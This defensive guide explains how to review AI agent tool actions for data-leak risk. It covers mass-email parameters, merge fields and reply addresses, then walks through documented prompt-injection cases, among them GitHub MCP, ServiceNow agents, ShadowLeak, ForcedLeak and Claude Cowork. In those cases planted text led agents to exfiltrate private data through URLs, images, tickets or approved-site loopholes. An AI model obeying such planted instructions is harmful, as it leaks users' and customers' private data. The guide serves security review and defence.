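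An approval dialog reduces the chance of an unnoticed leak only if it appears. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users turn on full automatic approval. The reviewer should therefore grade the action in the least supervised mode the product allows.

The reviewer should keep the three grades separate. A web request to any address can be more dangerous than a long message to a fixed internal team, and averaging the grades could hide that difference.

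### Hard cases

Read-only actions such as web searches can still be outbound, and their destination control grade depends on who receives the request. `fetch_html` is outbound with High destination control because the model can choose any public address, so an attacker could direct the request to their own server and read it. A web search is also outbound because the search company isn't entitled to the data, but its destination control is Low because an attacker may have no way to see the query. A search of the company's own database isn't outbound if only entitled staff can read the query and its logs.

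The chat window can create the same problem when it displays links. A Microsoft article on information-flow control, which tracks labels on data as it moves through a system, suggests treating displayed links as public channels unless they lead to an approved site.

A recipient inside the company may also have no right to the data. If a human resources assistant posts salaries in a channel for all staff, it has leaked them, although no message left the company. Posting the canteen menu there is harmless. The reviewer therefore sets the outbound label by comparing the action's audience with the people entitled to each kind of data the assistant can read. Checking whether an address ends in the company's domain isn't enough. Microsoft applies labels to files, documents, chats and caches as well as email, since users share all of these. An assistant that caches an answer for one employee and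 reuses it for another could leak data without sending a message.

Some actions don't send or read anything themselves, but they change what a later action does. In the outdoor shop, an action that adds an address to a customer group sends no email, but the next `send_campaign` call could deliver a message to that address. The reviewer labels the first action outbound and notes that the sending happens through `send_campaign`. Similarly, an action that subscribes the assistant to a news feed gets the ingesting label because it changes what a later action will read, even though it brings in no text immediately.

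An action can also make a leak harder to notice. Deleting emails from the sent folder discloses nothing, so it doesn't need an outbound label. But the model could use it to remove evidence of a leak, so the reviewer should rate the action that sends email as more likely to go unnoticed.

### When the answer is uncertain

A reviewer who can't rule out a label should apply it and record the assumption behind it. If a grade is uncertain, they should use the highest plausible value. The default hints in the Model Context Protocol are similarly conservative.

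Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Slack action that updates a user group, perhaps by changing its name. If the result also contains the group's old description, whoever wrote that description can put text in front of the model. The entry might read: "Ingesting, assuming that someone we don't trust can edit the description and that Slack returns it after an unrelated update." The server's source code supported the idea, but a live test needed a paid Slack workspace and permission to manage groups. Without the recorded assumption, a later reviewer might mistake the label for a confirmed finding, or delete it because the action appears only to write.

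This caution produces false alarms. MCPSec, which applies the same rule, flagged 81% of the actions it examined. When the researchers read the source code, they judged 35 of its 143 attack scenarios (24.5%) implausible and another three only partly plausible. The grades matter because a label that covers four in five actions does little to narrow the search.

Errors compound when a reviewer combines labels. If private-read and outbound labels were wrong as often as the ingesting labels in these scenarios, and the errors were independent, all three labels would be correct on only about 43% of three-action paths. This is a rough illustration, since Zhang and colleagues measured only the ingesting side. A missed label does more harm than a false alarm because the reviewer will never trace the paths that depend on it.

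Many false alarms are easy to rule out. In 24 of the 38 implausible or partly plausible scenarios, the action reduced the outside text to something like an identifier, a count or a status code. A test call can often reveal this. The researchers planted a harmless marker in sources they controlled and checked whether it came back in the result. A defender can do the same with a test account.

A test that shows no network traffic is weaker evidence about an outbound label than one that shows traffic. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared declared capabilities with observed behaviour for 33 projects. Fourteen declared a capability that could send data out but showed no network activity during the test, perhaps because the test didn't use the right arguments or accounts. Four showed network activity that their labels didn't cover. In one of these, an action for desktop settings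 tried to contact an outside server. A reviewer should remove an outbound label only after confirming from the code or the network's access rules that the action can't send data to anyone not entitled to it.

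## Judging a mass email action in context

It is hard to grade an action that mails a whole list from its definition alone, because the definition doesn't show who is on the list or what the model has read before the call. Suppose the outdoor shop's mailing company replaces `send_campaign` with a fuller version:

```
send_campaign(list_id, subject, body, attachment_id, reply_to, send_at)
```

One call sends a message to everyone on the list, either immediately or at the time in `send_at`. The reviewer should assume that the model can set all six values until the code shows otherwise.

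| Parameter | Who should set it | What it could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| `list_id` | The user or the application | Very little, but it decides who sees everything else |
| `subject` | The model | A password or access key |
| `body` | The model, perhaps within a template | Thousands of characters, plus any data the mail system adds |
| `attachment_id` | The user | A whole file, including one the model never opened |
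| `reply_to` | The application | Whatever the recipients write back |
| `send_at` | The user | Nothing, but it affects whether anyone is watching |

How much data a subject line can carry depends on the email service. The email marketing service Mailchimp cuts subjects off at about 150 characters, according to Workato's *Mailchimp Campaign Management MCP server*, which documents a ready-made set of Mailchimp actions. A subject of that length can hold three 40-character access keys.

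The model writes only a short identifier in `attachment_id`, but the mail system then attaches the matching file, which may contain millions of characters. The reviewer should therefore measure capacity by the largest available file. There is little to worry about if the identifiers cover only a folder of product photos, but if they cover the company's shared drive, `send_campaign` can itself read private data and needs the private-read label.

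The sending time matters because the shop's scheduled campaigns skip the approval dialog. A campaign set for Saturday night may also go out with nobody at work. But a delay gives staff a chance to cancel, and Workato's server has an `unschedule_campaign` action that works until sending begins. If the mail system reads the list only when it sends, someone who subscribes after the approval also gets the message.

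### Merge fields

A merge field is a placeholder that the mail system replaces with data about each recipient. The model writes `Hi {{firstName}}` once, and each recipient sees their own name. Mailchimp's *Add merge field* describes merge fields as belonging to an audience (Mailchimp's term for a mailing list), each with a type and an optional default value. A shop might use them to hold birthdays, loyalty points or account balances.

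Merge-field data goes from the contact database into the message without passing through the model. A filter that scans the model's calls for private data will therefore find only the placeholder. A reviewer who looks for private-read actions may find none, even though the application can email account balances. The safest approach is to treat every available merge field as data that `send_campaign` can read.

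Most uses are fine, because each recipient sees only their own details. The reviewer should look for four exceptions:

- **Fields the recipient shouldn't see.** A contact record may include a staff note about the customer, or a score predicting who will stop buying.
- **Copies to someone else.** Klaviyo's *Update campaign message*, from another email marketing company, lists optional CC and BCC addresses. If an action passes these on and the mail system copies every personalized message, one outsider could receive everybody's details.
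- **Test messages.** Workato's `send_test` emails a preview to any addresses in the call. The reviewer should check whether the mail system fills the preview with a real customer's data.
- **Links and images.** If a web address in the body contains a merge field, the recipient's mail program may send that person's data to the server at that address.

### The reply address

An attacker who controls `reply_to` can collect private data that the application never had. For example, a planted instruction could make the model send an email from the shop's genuine account asking customers to confirm their dates of birth, with replies going to the attacker. The customers' own knowledge would meet Willison's first condition, access to private data. Even ordinary replies to a newsletter can contain order numbers, complaints and phone numbers.

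The user may have asked for the campaign, but a malicious action description could still change its reply address, much as one changed an email's recipient in Li and Gao's experiment. A marketer could therefore approve the subject and body they wanted without noticing that the reply address had changed.

Some services set the reply address in a different action from the one that sends the email. In a Mailchimp connector documented by Microsoft, `reply_to` belongs to the action that creates a campaign, and another action sends it. The reviewer also needs to read the permitted values closely. In Dotdigital's *Create campaign*, the reply setting "Delete" keeps replies out of the company's account but still forwards them to the reply address if there is one.

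### Why a fixed list is weak protection

A developer might hardcode `list_id` so that the model can't choose the recipients. Destination control then drops to Low, but this protects private data only if the company also controls who is on the list.

Anyone can join a public newsletter, so an attacker can subscribe first and plant the instruction later. Many services require new subscribers to click a link in a confirmation email, but this proves only that the attacker controls the address.

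The sign-up form may also let the attacker send instructions to the model. Mailchimp's merge fields can appear on the form, and a stranger can write instructions in them, just as in the shop's delivery notes. Klaviyo marks its `get_profiles`, `get_profile` and `get_events` actions as containing user-generated content for this reason. Klaviyo's *Connect to the MCP server* describes a setting that disables such actions, but they are available by default. The sample configuration for the local version turns them off, so the reviewer has to check which settings the developer used. If these actions are available, a single sign-up could both give the model an instruction and add the attacker's address to the list.

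A closed list is safer, but other actions may be able to change who receives a message. Workato's server has 14 actions, and six of them could do this:

| Action | How it could change who receives a message |
|---|---|
| `add_contact` | Adds someone to a list, with the option to subscribe them immediately |
| `update_contact` | Changes a contact's subscription status |
| `tag_contact` | Adds someone to a tagged group that a campaign may target |
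| `create_audience` | Creates a new list |
| `update_campaign` | Switches a campaign to a different list |
| `send_test` | Emails the campaign to any specified addresses |

The last one deserves the closest look because, for exfiltration, it works like a single email to an address the model can choose. Workato describes it as a safe way to preview a campaign because the message doesn't go to the full list.

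Workato requires explicit user confirmation before `send_campaign` but doesn't state the same requirement for `send_test`. The reviewer should test both and find out whether code enforces the confirmation or the confirmation is only an instruction in the description. As long as the model can call `send_test` or `add_contact`, the reviewer should grade destination control High, even if the developer has fixed the list.

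### A trial with a campaign action

Zhao and colleagues tested an attack that ended with a campaign action. The user asked Cursor to fetch a web page in which the researchers had planted instructions. The model then read a Slack channel's history and called `create_campaign` on a server for Instantly, a service that sends sales emails. The attack leaked private data in four of ten runs.

The study used Cursor's default "Auto" model with automatic execution turned on, so nobody had to approve the calls. It first came out in September 2025, and newer models may resist the attack better. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 12% to 74%. A chain that ended in a single Gmail message succeeded eight times out of ten, but it used a different private-read action, so the gap doesn't show that campaigns are safer.

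The researchers counted a run as successful if the data reached the intended recipient, but they don't explain how the campaign got that recipient. *create_campaign*, an entry in Glama's directory of MCP servers, describes what is probably the same action. Its `email_list` parameter contains the accounts that send the campaign, and it has no parameter for recipients. Instantly's developer documentation mentions a separate action, `create_lead`, and Instantly shows a newly created campaign as a draft that is ready to activate, so delivery probably needed further steps. The trial is good evidence that planted text can make a model put private messages into a campaign, but weaker evidence about how easily an attacker can receive them.

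Glama's entry also includes a `confirm_creation` parameter, which the caller should set to true to proceed. The model can set that value itself, so it doesn't prove that a person approved anything. The definition also sets `destructiveHint` to false. That is reasonable for an action that only adds a campaign, but the hint has no bearing on whether the action can leak data.

### How mass email compares with single emails

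Suppose the email body can hold 10,000 characters and each customer record takes up 100, so one call can carry 100 records. If the list has 20,000 subscribers, the attacker needs only one address on it, but all 20,000 recipients see the leak. Each call therefore results in 2 million disclosures of a record to a person. Sending all 20,000 customers' records would take 200 calls.

An email with the same limit sent to one recipient can also carry 100 records, so mass email gives the attacker no extra capacity. It does expose the theft to up to 19,999 other recipients.

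| | Single email | Mass email |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per call | 100 records | 100 records |
| People who see the leak | 1 | Up to 20,000 |
| How the attacker receives it | The model writes their address | They are on the list, or an action adds them |
| Visibility | Low, unless someone checks the sent messages | High, but often only after delivery |
| Reversibility | Nobody can reliably recall it | The same, with far more people to contact |

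If a campaign went to about 20,000 people and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a strange message, the company could expect about 20 reports. An attacker who wants secrecy would probably prefer a single email and use a campaign only if the application had no better outbound action. An attacker who wants to embarrass the company might prefer the campaign. In an accidental leak, nobody chooses the quieter route, so much of the harm depends on how many people receive the message.

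The difference disappears when the list is very small. With Workato's server, a model could create a new audience and add one contact to it. A campaign sent to that audience would have no other recipients to notice it, so the reviewer should judge the chance of going unnoticed based on the smallest list the model can select or create.

Sending speed also affects how much harm staff can prevent. Workato warns that nobody can recall a sent campaign, and its `unschedule_campaign` action has no effect after sending starts. Campaigns in Instantly go out more slowly. The code in Glama's entry limits a campaign to 100 sending accounts and 30 emails per account per day, or 3,000 emails a day. A campaign to 20,000 people would take seven sending days, so staff who noticed on the first day could pause it and spare most recipients. Pausing wouldn't help if the attacker's address was among the first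 3,000.

### The same action in four applications

The following invented applications all use the same `send_campaign` definition, but they differ in what the model can read and who receives the message.

| Application | Private data within reach | Recipients | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing tool with approved templates | None | Customers | Low |
| Support assistant | Customers' tickets | Customers | Severe |
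| Newsletter assistant | Depends on its sources | Anyone who subscribes | Low to severe |
| Human resources assistant | Personnel files | All staff | Severe |

In the marketing tool, the model chooses an approved template and writes a headline. If the templates also fix the merge fields, attachments and reply address, the worst likely outcome is sending the wrong promotion. The reviewer should still check that the tool cannot read private data, because marketing servers often can. Workato's *MailChimp Marketing Reports MCP server* describes a separate read-only server, but Workato's sending server can also search for contacts.

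Another marketing service, Customer.io, limits what the model can read by default. According to *Get started with the Customer.io MCP server*, a new connection can read people and segments, but not personal data that the company has classified as sensitive. Reading that data requires a separate permission, which an administrator must first make available. The protection depends on the company classifying its data correctly, because the model could still read private data in an unclassified field.

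The support assistant is much more dangerous. Anyone can write a ticket, and the tickets contain other customers' addresses and complaints. An attacker could plant an instruction in one ticket that makes the model copy details from the others into a campaign. The attacker may already be on the mailing list as a customer, and would then receive those details. A support team might want mass email to announce an outage, but a fixed message is enough for that, so a model that has just read the tickets doesn't need to write the text.

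For the newsletter assistant, sending a message amounts to publishing it. The reviewer should ask whether the assistant can read anything the company wouldn't put on its public website, such as unreleased prices or a supplier's contract terms. If it can't, the email is about as risky as a blog post. If it can, the model may include an internal note in the newsletter by mistake, even if nobody attacks the system. If the assistant also gathers stories from the web, attackers can plant instructions in the pages it reads.

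The human resources assistant, like the earlier one that posted salaries to a staff channel, can leak data to colleagues. If a manager asks it to announce a new holiday policy and it attaches a spreadsheet of sick leave because the file has a similar name, every colleague can see who was ill and for how long. If the assistant reads job applications, strangers could also steer it by putting instructions in them. The reviewer should check who is on the all-staff list, since it may include contractors or shared mailboxes.

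### Questions for any bulk-messaging action

These questions apply to text messages and chat broadcasts as well as email:

1. Does the call send the message, schedule it or only create a draft? If it creates a draft, which action sends it?
2. Who is on each list, and who can join? Can another action add or change recipients?
3. What is the smallest audience that the model can select or create?
4. Can the model set a test, copy or reply address?
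5. Which merge fields and files can the message include, and is every recipient entitled to see them?
6. What could the model have read before writing the message, and could an outsider have written any of it?
7. Does the person who approves the message see its full text, recipients, attachments and reply address? Do scheduled and test messages need the same approval?
8. How quickly do the messages go out, and who would notice a leak in time to stop the rest?

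## Other ordinary actions that can carry data out

Unlike sending an email, many actions can disclose data without naming a recipient. An outsider may be able to open a ticket that the model edits, or may run the server that receives a page request. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's advice to administrators that a write action is risky, even in a trusted app, if many people can see its effects or if administrators can't verify who sees them.

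The remaining outbound actions fall into four groups, according to how the outsider comes to see the data:

| How the outsider sees the data | Typical actions | What should alert a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| They receive a message or invitation | Chat messages, calendar events, file sharing | Parameters for attendees, followers or copies; automatic notifications |
| They open a record | Editing documents, tickets, issues or customer records | A parameter that selects the record; uncertainty about who can read it |
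| Their server receives a request | Page fetches, searches, image loading | A parameter that accepts a web address; answers that display images |
| They read the same storage | File uploads, caches, package stores | A service that many customers share; a credential that can write as well as read |

Most of the documented cases are demonstrations in which researchers planted the text themselves and took data from test accounts. They show that a path worked in a particular product, but not that criminals used it. Many of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks.

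Some attacks have had real victims. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) describes a software supply-chain attack whose malware used AI agents on victims' computers to help steal credentials. In another case, users installed a malicious MCP server that posed as one for the email service Postmark. Both attacks ran the attacker's own code on the victim's side, whereas the demonstrations in GitHub, ServiceNow and ChatGPT needed only planted text.

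### Messages and invitations

Suppose the outdoor shop's assistant gains a `create_event` action, with parameters for a title, a time, a description and a list of attendees. Calendar services commonly email the title and description to every attendee. If the model can put any address in the attendee list, the action should get the same grades as `send_email`.

Some actions disclose more than the model writes. An action that shares a document may take only a file ID and an address, but the new reader gets the whole file and perhaps its earlier versions. Adding a guest to an old calendar event can reveal notes that someone wrote months ago. As with email attachments, the reviewer should grade capacity by what the recipient can see.

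Automatic notifications are easy to miss because an action's definition has no parameter for them. For example, a ticketing system may email a comment on a support ticket to everyone who follows the ticket, including the customer who opened it. The reviewer can check the system's notification settings, or add a comment to a test ticket and see who gets an email.

An email can leak data even when its only recipient already has access to that data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a page of his weblog, covers a case from May 2026 in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an assistant for office tasks. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and its messages could contain images stored on outside servers. When the user opened a message, their mail program sent a request for the image to the attacker's server. The address of that request could include a link to a file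 in OneDrive, Microsoft's file store. Such links can work without signing in, so the attacker could download the file.

A reviewer who considered only the recipient would have rated this action's destination control Low. The inventory's side-effects field should therefore record what happens when somebody opens the message, including whether it loads images from other sites.

### Documents, tickets and other shared records

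When the model writes to a record, it discloses the text to everyone who can read that record. A parameter such as `ticket_id` or `repository` therefore determines who receives the data, as an email address does. If the model can set it, an attacker can direct data to any record they can open.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this using the official MCP server for GitHub, where developers store code in public or private repositories. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* points out that the server could read issues, access any repository the user could, and submit pull requests. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* describes a user who worked on one public and one private repository through Claude Desktop. The researchers posted an issue containing an instruction for the agent in the public repository. When the agent read the issue, it followed the instruction,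 collecting private information and putting it in a pull request that anyone could view.

DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers called the problem architectural, because the server worked properly. GitHub therefore couldn't fix it by correcting a line of code. Developers could prevent the leak by checking each action before approving it, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow". BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) recommends giving the assistant access only to the repositories it needs. The agent would have had no private code to leak if its credential had covered only the public repository.

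Listing the credential's real scope and the pull request's audience in the inventory would have shown the risk. The credential could access every repository the user could open, and anyone on the internet can read a pull request in a public repository.

The outsider can also be a colleague or customer with an ordinary account. ServiceNow sells software for handling companies' IT tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni set up two of the ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent categorized tickets, and the other could read, create and update them.

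Costello then logged in as a user who could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and planted an instruction in the description of his own ticket. When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with that ticket, it called on the second agent, which copied the description of a private ticket into Costello's, where he could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The access controls would have stopped Costello from opening the private ticket himself, but the agents ran with the administrator's permissions.

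In other tests, the agents emailed data out or gave a user the administrator role.

A list of the categorizing agent's own actions would have shown nothing alarming. The agent could enlist the second agent because of three default settings: the underlying model supported cooperation between agents, agents in the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each newly published agent was visible to its teammates. A reviewer who followed those settings would have found an action that could copy text into any ticket, including a stranger's.

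ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the company declined to change the product but updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, ServiceNow also emailed its customers, and the feature was still on by default in early 2026. Costello thinks companies should have to opt in.

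ServiceNow's position is defensible in one sense, since the feature is meant to let specialized agents cooperate, and every component did what its settings allowed. But that also means customers can't wait for a patch. Costello advises them to require approval for actions that change records or send email, and to put agents in separate teams so that a harmless one can't call on a powerful one. They should also check a system setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's actions run without approval if any one of them does.

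### Page requests, searches and images

Like `fetch_html`, any action that opens web pages can send data out in the address it requests. The site's server can record that data even if the page doesn't exist.

*ShadowLeak*, a report from the security company Radware, describes a leak of this kind in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and then writes a report. The user had connected Gmail and allowed web browsing. Radware sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for research on that day's emails, the agent took an employee's name and home address from another email and put them in the URL of a page it opened on Radware's server.

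The user saw no sign of the request and didn't have to approve it. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer's network monitoring couldn't have detected it. Radware's first attempts failed, but it says the final version worked every time. Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

The inventory line for browsing would have shown this risk if it had recorded that the agent could open any address, which wasn't obvious from the product's settings. Radware learned the name of the page-opening action by asking the agent about its capabilities, which is a good reason to cross-check the inventory by asking the agent too.

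After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering link addresses, so it could open links only exactly as it received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that this wasn't enough. If an outsider supplies many links, the model's choice of which to open can reveal data, just as a choice from a list of parameter values can. Radware reported the leak on 26 September 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates the fix to mid-December. aggregoctt's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a copy of a press article, says that ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat.

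Radware also used ChatGPT's memory to keep the leak going. ChatGPT saved instructions to memory from a file that the user had shared, then followed them in later conversations. OpenAI's rule for keeping memory and connectors apart covered only one order of use, so ChatGPT could still read memory first and then use a connector. The reviewer should therefore label memory as ingesting as well as private-read if the application can save anything it finds in a file or message.

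A similar leak came to light in July 2026 in Claude's `web_fetch` action. According to Willison, Anthropic allowed the action to open addresses typed by the user, addresses returned by a search, and links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site whose links let the model reveal the user's name, home city and employer through the pages it visited. The model had this information from its memory of past conversations, so the attack didn't need a connected mailbox. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, stopped the action from following links on fetched pages.

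For any action with a `url` parameter, the reviewer should ask whether the model can alter the addresses and who can supply them. If people who send emails or publish web pages can supply them, the action keeps its outbound label.

Web searches usually get a Low grade for destination control, but the workplace application Notion was an exception. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram reported that its search action accepted a web address in place of search terms. Hidden text in a PDF made the agent read a list of clients and then "search" for an address containing their names and revenue, which sent the data to the attacker's server. Willison suggested that Notion could stop the search action from accepting addresses. A definition with a string parameter called `query` wouldn't show that a search action accepts addresses, but a reviewer can check with the same server-log test as for images.

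Searches of connected apps need a similar check. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI considers a connector less risky if it searches a copy of the data that OpenAI already holds, because the query doesn't trigger a live request to another service. The inventory should record whether each connector searches a stored copy or sends live requests.

Image loading is the least visible of these channels. EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and disclosed in June 2025, is an example. Radware groups it with leaks that happen when the user's own program displays attacker-controlled content, such as an image.

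Willison gives a fuller account of ForcedLeak, a flaw that Sasi Levi and Noma Security found in Salesforce's Agentforce in 2025. Salesforce stores a company's records of customers and sales enquiries, and strangers can submit an enquiry through a web form. The researchers planted instructions in an enquiry, and when an employee asked Agentforce about it, the answer included an image whose URL contained the email addresses of other potential customers.

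Salesforce allowed the page to load images only from a list of approved sites, which should have prevented this. However, one domain on the list had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list and blocked its agent from producing links to untrusted sites. The inventory should include the chat window's list of approved image sources, with each domain's owner and registration expiry date.

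Approved lists can also fail because attackers may be able to use a reputable site too. In November 2025, Willison described a leak in Antigravity, Google's tool for writing code with AI. Its browser could visit only approved sites by default, but the list included a service where anyone can create an address and read the requests that arrive there. Google has listed data exfiltration through the browser as a known issue that it is working to fix.

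### Storage that two parties can read

An attacker who can read a place where the application writes can collect data there without being sent it directly. Shared folders and public file stores are obvious examples, and a reviewer can treat them like shared records. A service with separate accounts for each customer can be just as open if the attacker also has an account.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, limits outgoing web traffic to a list of approved sites. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor got files past this limit because the list included Anthropic's own developer service. Willison explains that the planted instruction included the attacker's access key for that service. The agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The reviewer should check whether the credential in a request to an approved site determines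 who receives the data. If it does, the application must also control which credential the agent uses.

A more obscure example came to light in September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in isolated environments called containers, which have no direct internet access. OpenAI connected them to an internal package store so they could install software packages. Containers from different accounts couldn't contact one another, but they could all reach this store.

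ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains the mistake that Check Point, a security company, found. The containers' credentials were supposed to be for fetching packages, but they also allowed a container to change the labels attached to items in the store. A container belonging to another account could then read those labels. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's description of the result as a "shared clipboard".

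The attacker still had to get an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways: a prompt the victim pastes, a shared conversation the victim opens, or a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT configured by someone else). When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered as usual, but it also collected email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it in the store for the attacker's session to pick up.

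OpenAI has shut down the store involved. Gulf News' *ChatGPT security flaw raises concerns over private data* stresses that the finding shows a weakness but doesn't mean attackers are secretly reading everyone's accounts.

No action definition mentioned the package store, and OpenAI's customers had no way to inspect it. But a company that runs its own code-execution environment can list every internal service the environment can reach, then check whether the credentials inside it allow writing to those services and whether other users' environments can read what is written.

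### Which leaks a careful reading would have caught

Check Point has found two other ways to get data out of ChatGPT without using a declared action. In one, the code-execution environment couldn't open ordinary internet connections, but it could still look up website names, and those lookups could carry data out. Check Point Research notes that ChatGPT presented outbound data sharing as restricted and visible to the user. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already identified the problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

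The other affected Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks most outgoing requests. According to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*, data could still leave through the window where ChatGPT previews web pages it has written. The victim had to chat with a custom GPT made by the attacker, and in the older desktop application the leak didn't require a click. On 18 September 2026, OpenAI removed the permissions that allowed the leak, and Check Point confirmed that its technique had stopped working.

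The cases differ in how much an inventory would have shown beforehand:

| Case | Inventory line that shows the risk | Would a careful reading have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server | Credential covers private repositories; anyone can read a public pull request | Yes |
| ServiceNow agents | Can call an agent that updates any ticket | Yes, if the inventory includes reachable agents |
| ShadowLeak | Browser can open any address | Yes |
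| ZombieAgent and `web_fetch` | Browser can open links that outsiders supply | Yes, but the restriction might have looked sufficient |
| Claude Cowork | Approved sites include a service open to anyone with a key | Yes, from the network settings |
| ForcedLeak | Chat window loads images from a listed domain that has expired | Yes, from the display settings and a check of each domain |
| Copilot Cowork | Messages to the user can load outside images | Probably only with a test |
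| Notion search | Search accepts web addresses | Probably only with a test |
| ChatGPT's package store, name lookups and page preview | None | No |

These judgements benefit from hindsight. In October 2025, a reviewer who knew that ChatGPT could no longer alter addresses might reasonably have concluded that page requests were safe. The table omits EchoLeak because the general description of an image leak doesn't show which setting a reviewer should have checked.

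Even in the package store case, an inventory would have listed both code execution and access to Gmail. A reviewer who kept code execution labeled as outbound until the network rules proved otherwise would have been right, without knowing how the data could get out. But many reviewers would have accepted the lack of direct internet access as proof that the data couldn't get out.

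## Tracing the paths from private data to an outsider

Searching for data leaks takes much less work than checking every combination of actions. Invariant Labs (2025) argues that a reviewer has to consider every combination, because the model might use any of them at run time. Twelve actions can form 4,096 combinations (2¹², counting the empty one), even before considering the order of the calls.

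The result of every action goes into one shared context. Once a stranger's email and a confidential file are both in the conversation, the model can copy the file into any parameter it writes. A leak caused by a planted instruction therefore needs only one ingesting action, one private-read action and one outbound action. If a session includes all three labels, the reviewer should assume that a path exists. The number of paths to check is:

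(ingesting actions) × (private-read actions) × (outbound actions)

### Counting the paths in a sales-support assistant

Suppose a company's sales team uses an assistant with these twelve actions:

| Action | Ingesting | Private-read | Outbound |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Yes | Yes | |
| `get_ticket` | Yes | Yes | |
| `search_crm` | Yes | Yes | |
| `fetch_web_page` | Yes | | Yes |
| `read_shared_drive` | | Yes | |
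| `update_ticket` | | | Yes |
| `create_calendar_event` | | | Yes |
| `send_email` | | | Yes |
| `send_campaign` | | | Yes |
| `add_contact_to_list` | | | |
| `create_internal_note` | | | |
| `get_exchange_rate` | | | |

The CRM (customer relationship management system) holds the company's records of customers and sales enquiries. `search_crm` is an ingesting action because strangers can submit an enquiry through the company's website.

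The assistant has four ingesting actions, four private-read actions and five outbound actions, which makes 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 paths. Nineteen use only two different actions. In 15 of these, one action supplies both the planted instruction and the private data, as when `read_inbox` returns a stranger's email along with confidential ones. In the other four, the model calls `fetch_web_page` twice, once to read the attacker's page and once to send the private data out in a URL.

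The count does not depend on the order of the first two steps. If the user has already asked for a summary of a contract, the contract is in the context before the planted text arrives, and the model only has to make the outbound call.

The total depends on the labels being right. `read_shared_drive` isn't labeled as ingesting because the reviewer assumed that only staff write the files on the drive. If staff also save customers' attachments there, the action needs the ingesting label and the total rises to 100. Untrusted text that a user pastes into the chat would be another source and would add 20 paths.

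The reviewer should count the paths separately for each kind of session. Model Context Protocol describes risk as a property of the session rather than of any single server. If managers have `send_campaign` and sales clerks don't, the clerks' sessions have 64 paths instead of 80.

### Unlabelled actions that still matter

The outdoor shop's `add_contact_to_list` has an outbound label because it can change who receives the next `send_campaign`. When counting paths, it's simpler to attach the action to the 16 paths that end in `send_campaign`, because the data leaves through that call and counting the action separately would count the same leak twice. The reviewer still raises destination control on those 16 paths to High.

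`create_internal_note` adds a note to a customer's CRM record, which only the sales team can read. Nothing leaves the company, but `search_crm` can return the note in a later session. Suppose the assistant summarizes a ticket on Monday and copies an instruction planted in the ticket into the note. On Thursday, a colleague asks about the same customer, and the model reads the instruction even though nobody has opened the ticket that day.

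Like saved memory, notes can carry private data from the shared drive into a session that has no access to the drive. A company that split the assistant in two to keep untrusted text away from private files would need to check whether both halves could use the same notes.

`get_exchange_rate` can stay unlabelled if it takes two currency codes and returns a number from a table the company downloads each morning. If it sent each request to an outside provider, the reviewer would have to consider labelling it outbound.

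*X-AgentRed* (2026) describes a systematic way to find helpers such as `add_contact_to_list`. An LLM lists each action's effects and the conditions it needs to run. It then considers actions in pairs and adds an arrow to a graph if the first action's effect could satisfy a condition of the second. Following the arrows produces longer candidate paths. Each arrow shows only a possible dependency, since the second action may have other conditions that nothing satisfies.

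A reviewer can do this by hand for a small application. Twelve actions form 132 ordered pairs, and only 60 of them involve at least one of the three unlabelled actions. For `add_contact_to_list` and `send_campaign`, the reviewer would ask whether adding an address to a list could help an attacker receive a campaign.

### Toxic flow analysis

In July 2025, Invariant Labs introduced "toxic flow analysis", an automated search for such paths. A toxic flow is a sequence of actions that are harmless individually but together let an attacker cause damage. The analysis first builds a flow graph of the sequences in which an agent might call its actions. The graph records how far each action can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could be an exfiltration sink, a place where data can leave. The analysis then identifies and scores the dangerous sequences.

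Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two kinds of flow. A data leak flow needs actions matching the three labels, so the sales-support assistant's 80 paths would all be candidates. A destructive flow needs only untrusted content and an action that can do irreversible harm, such as deleting files or sending money. A review for exfiltration can miss a destructive flow because it may not leak anything.

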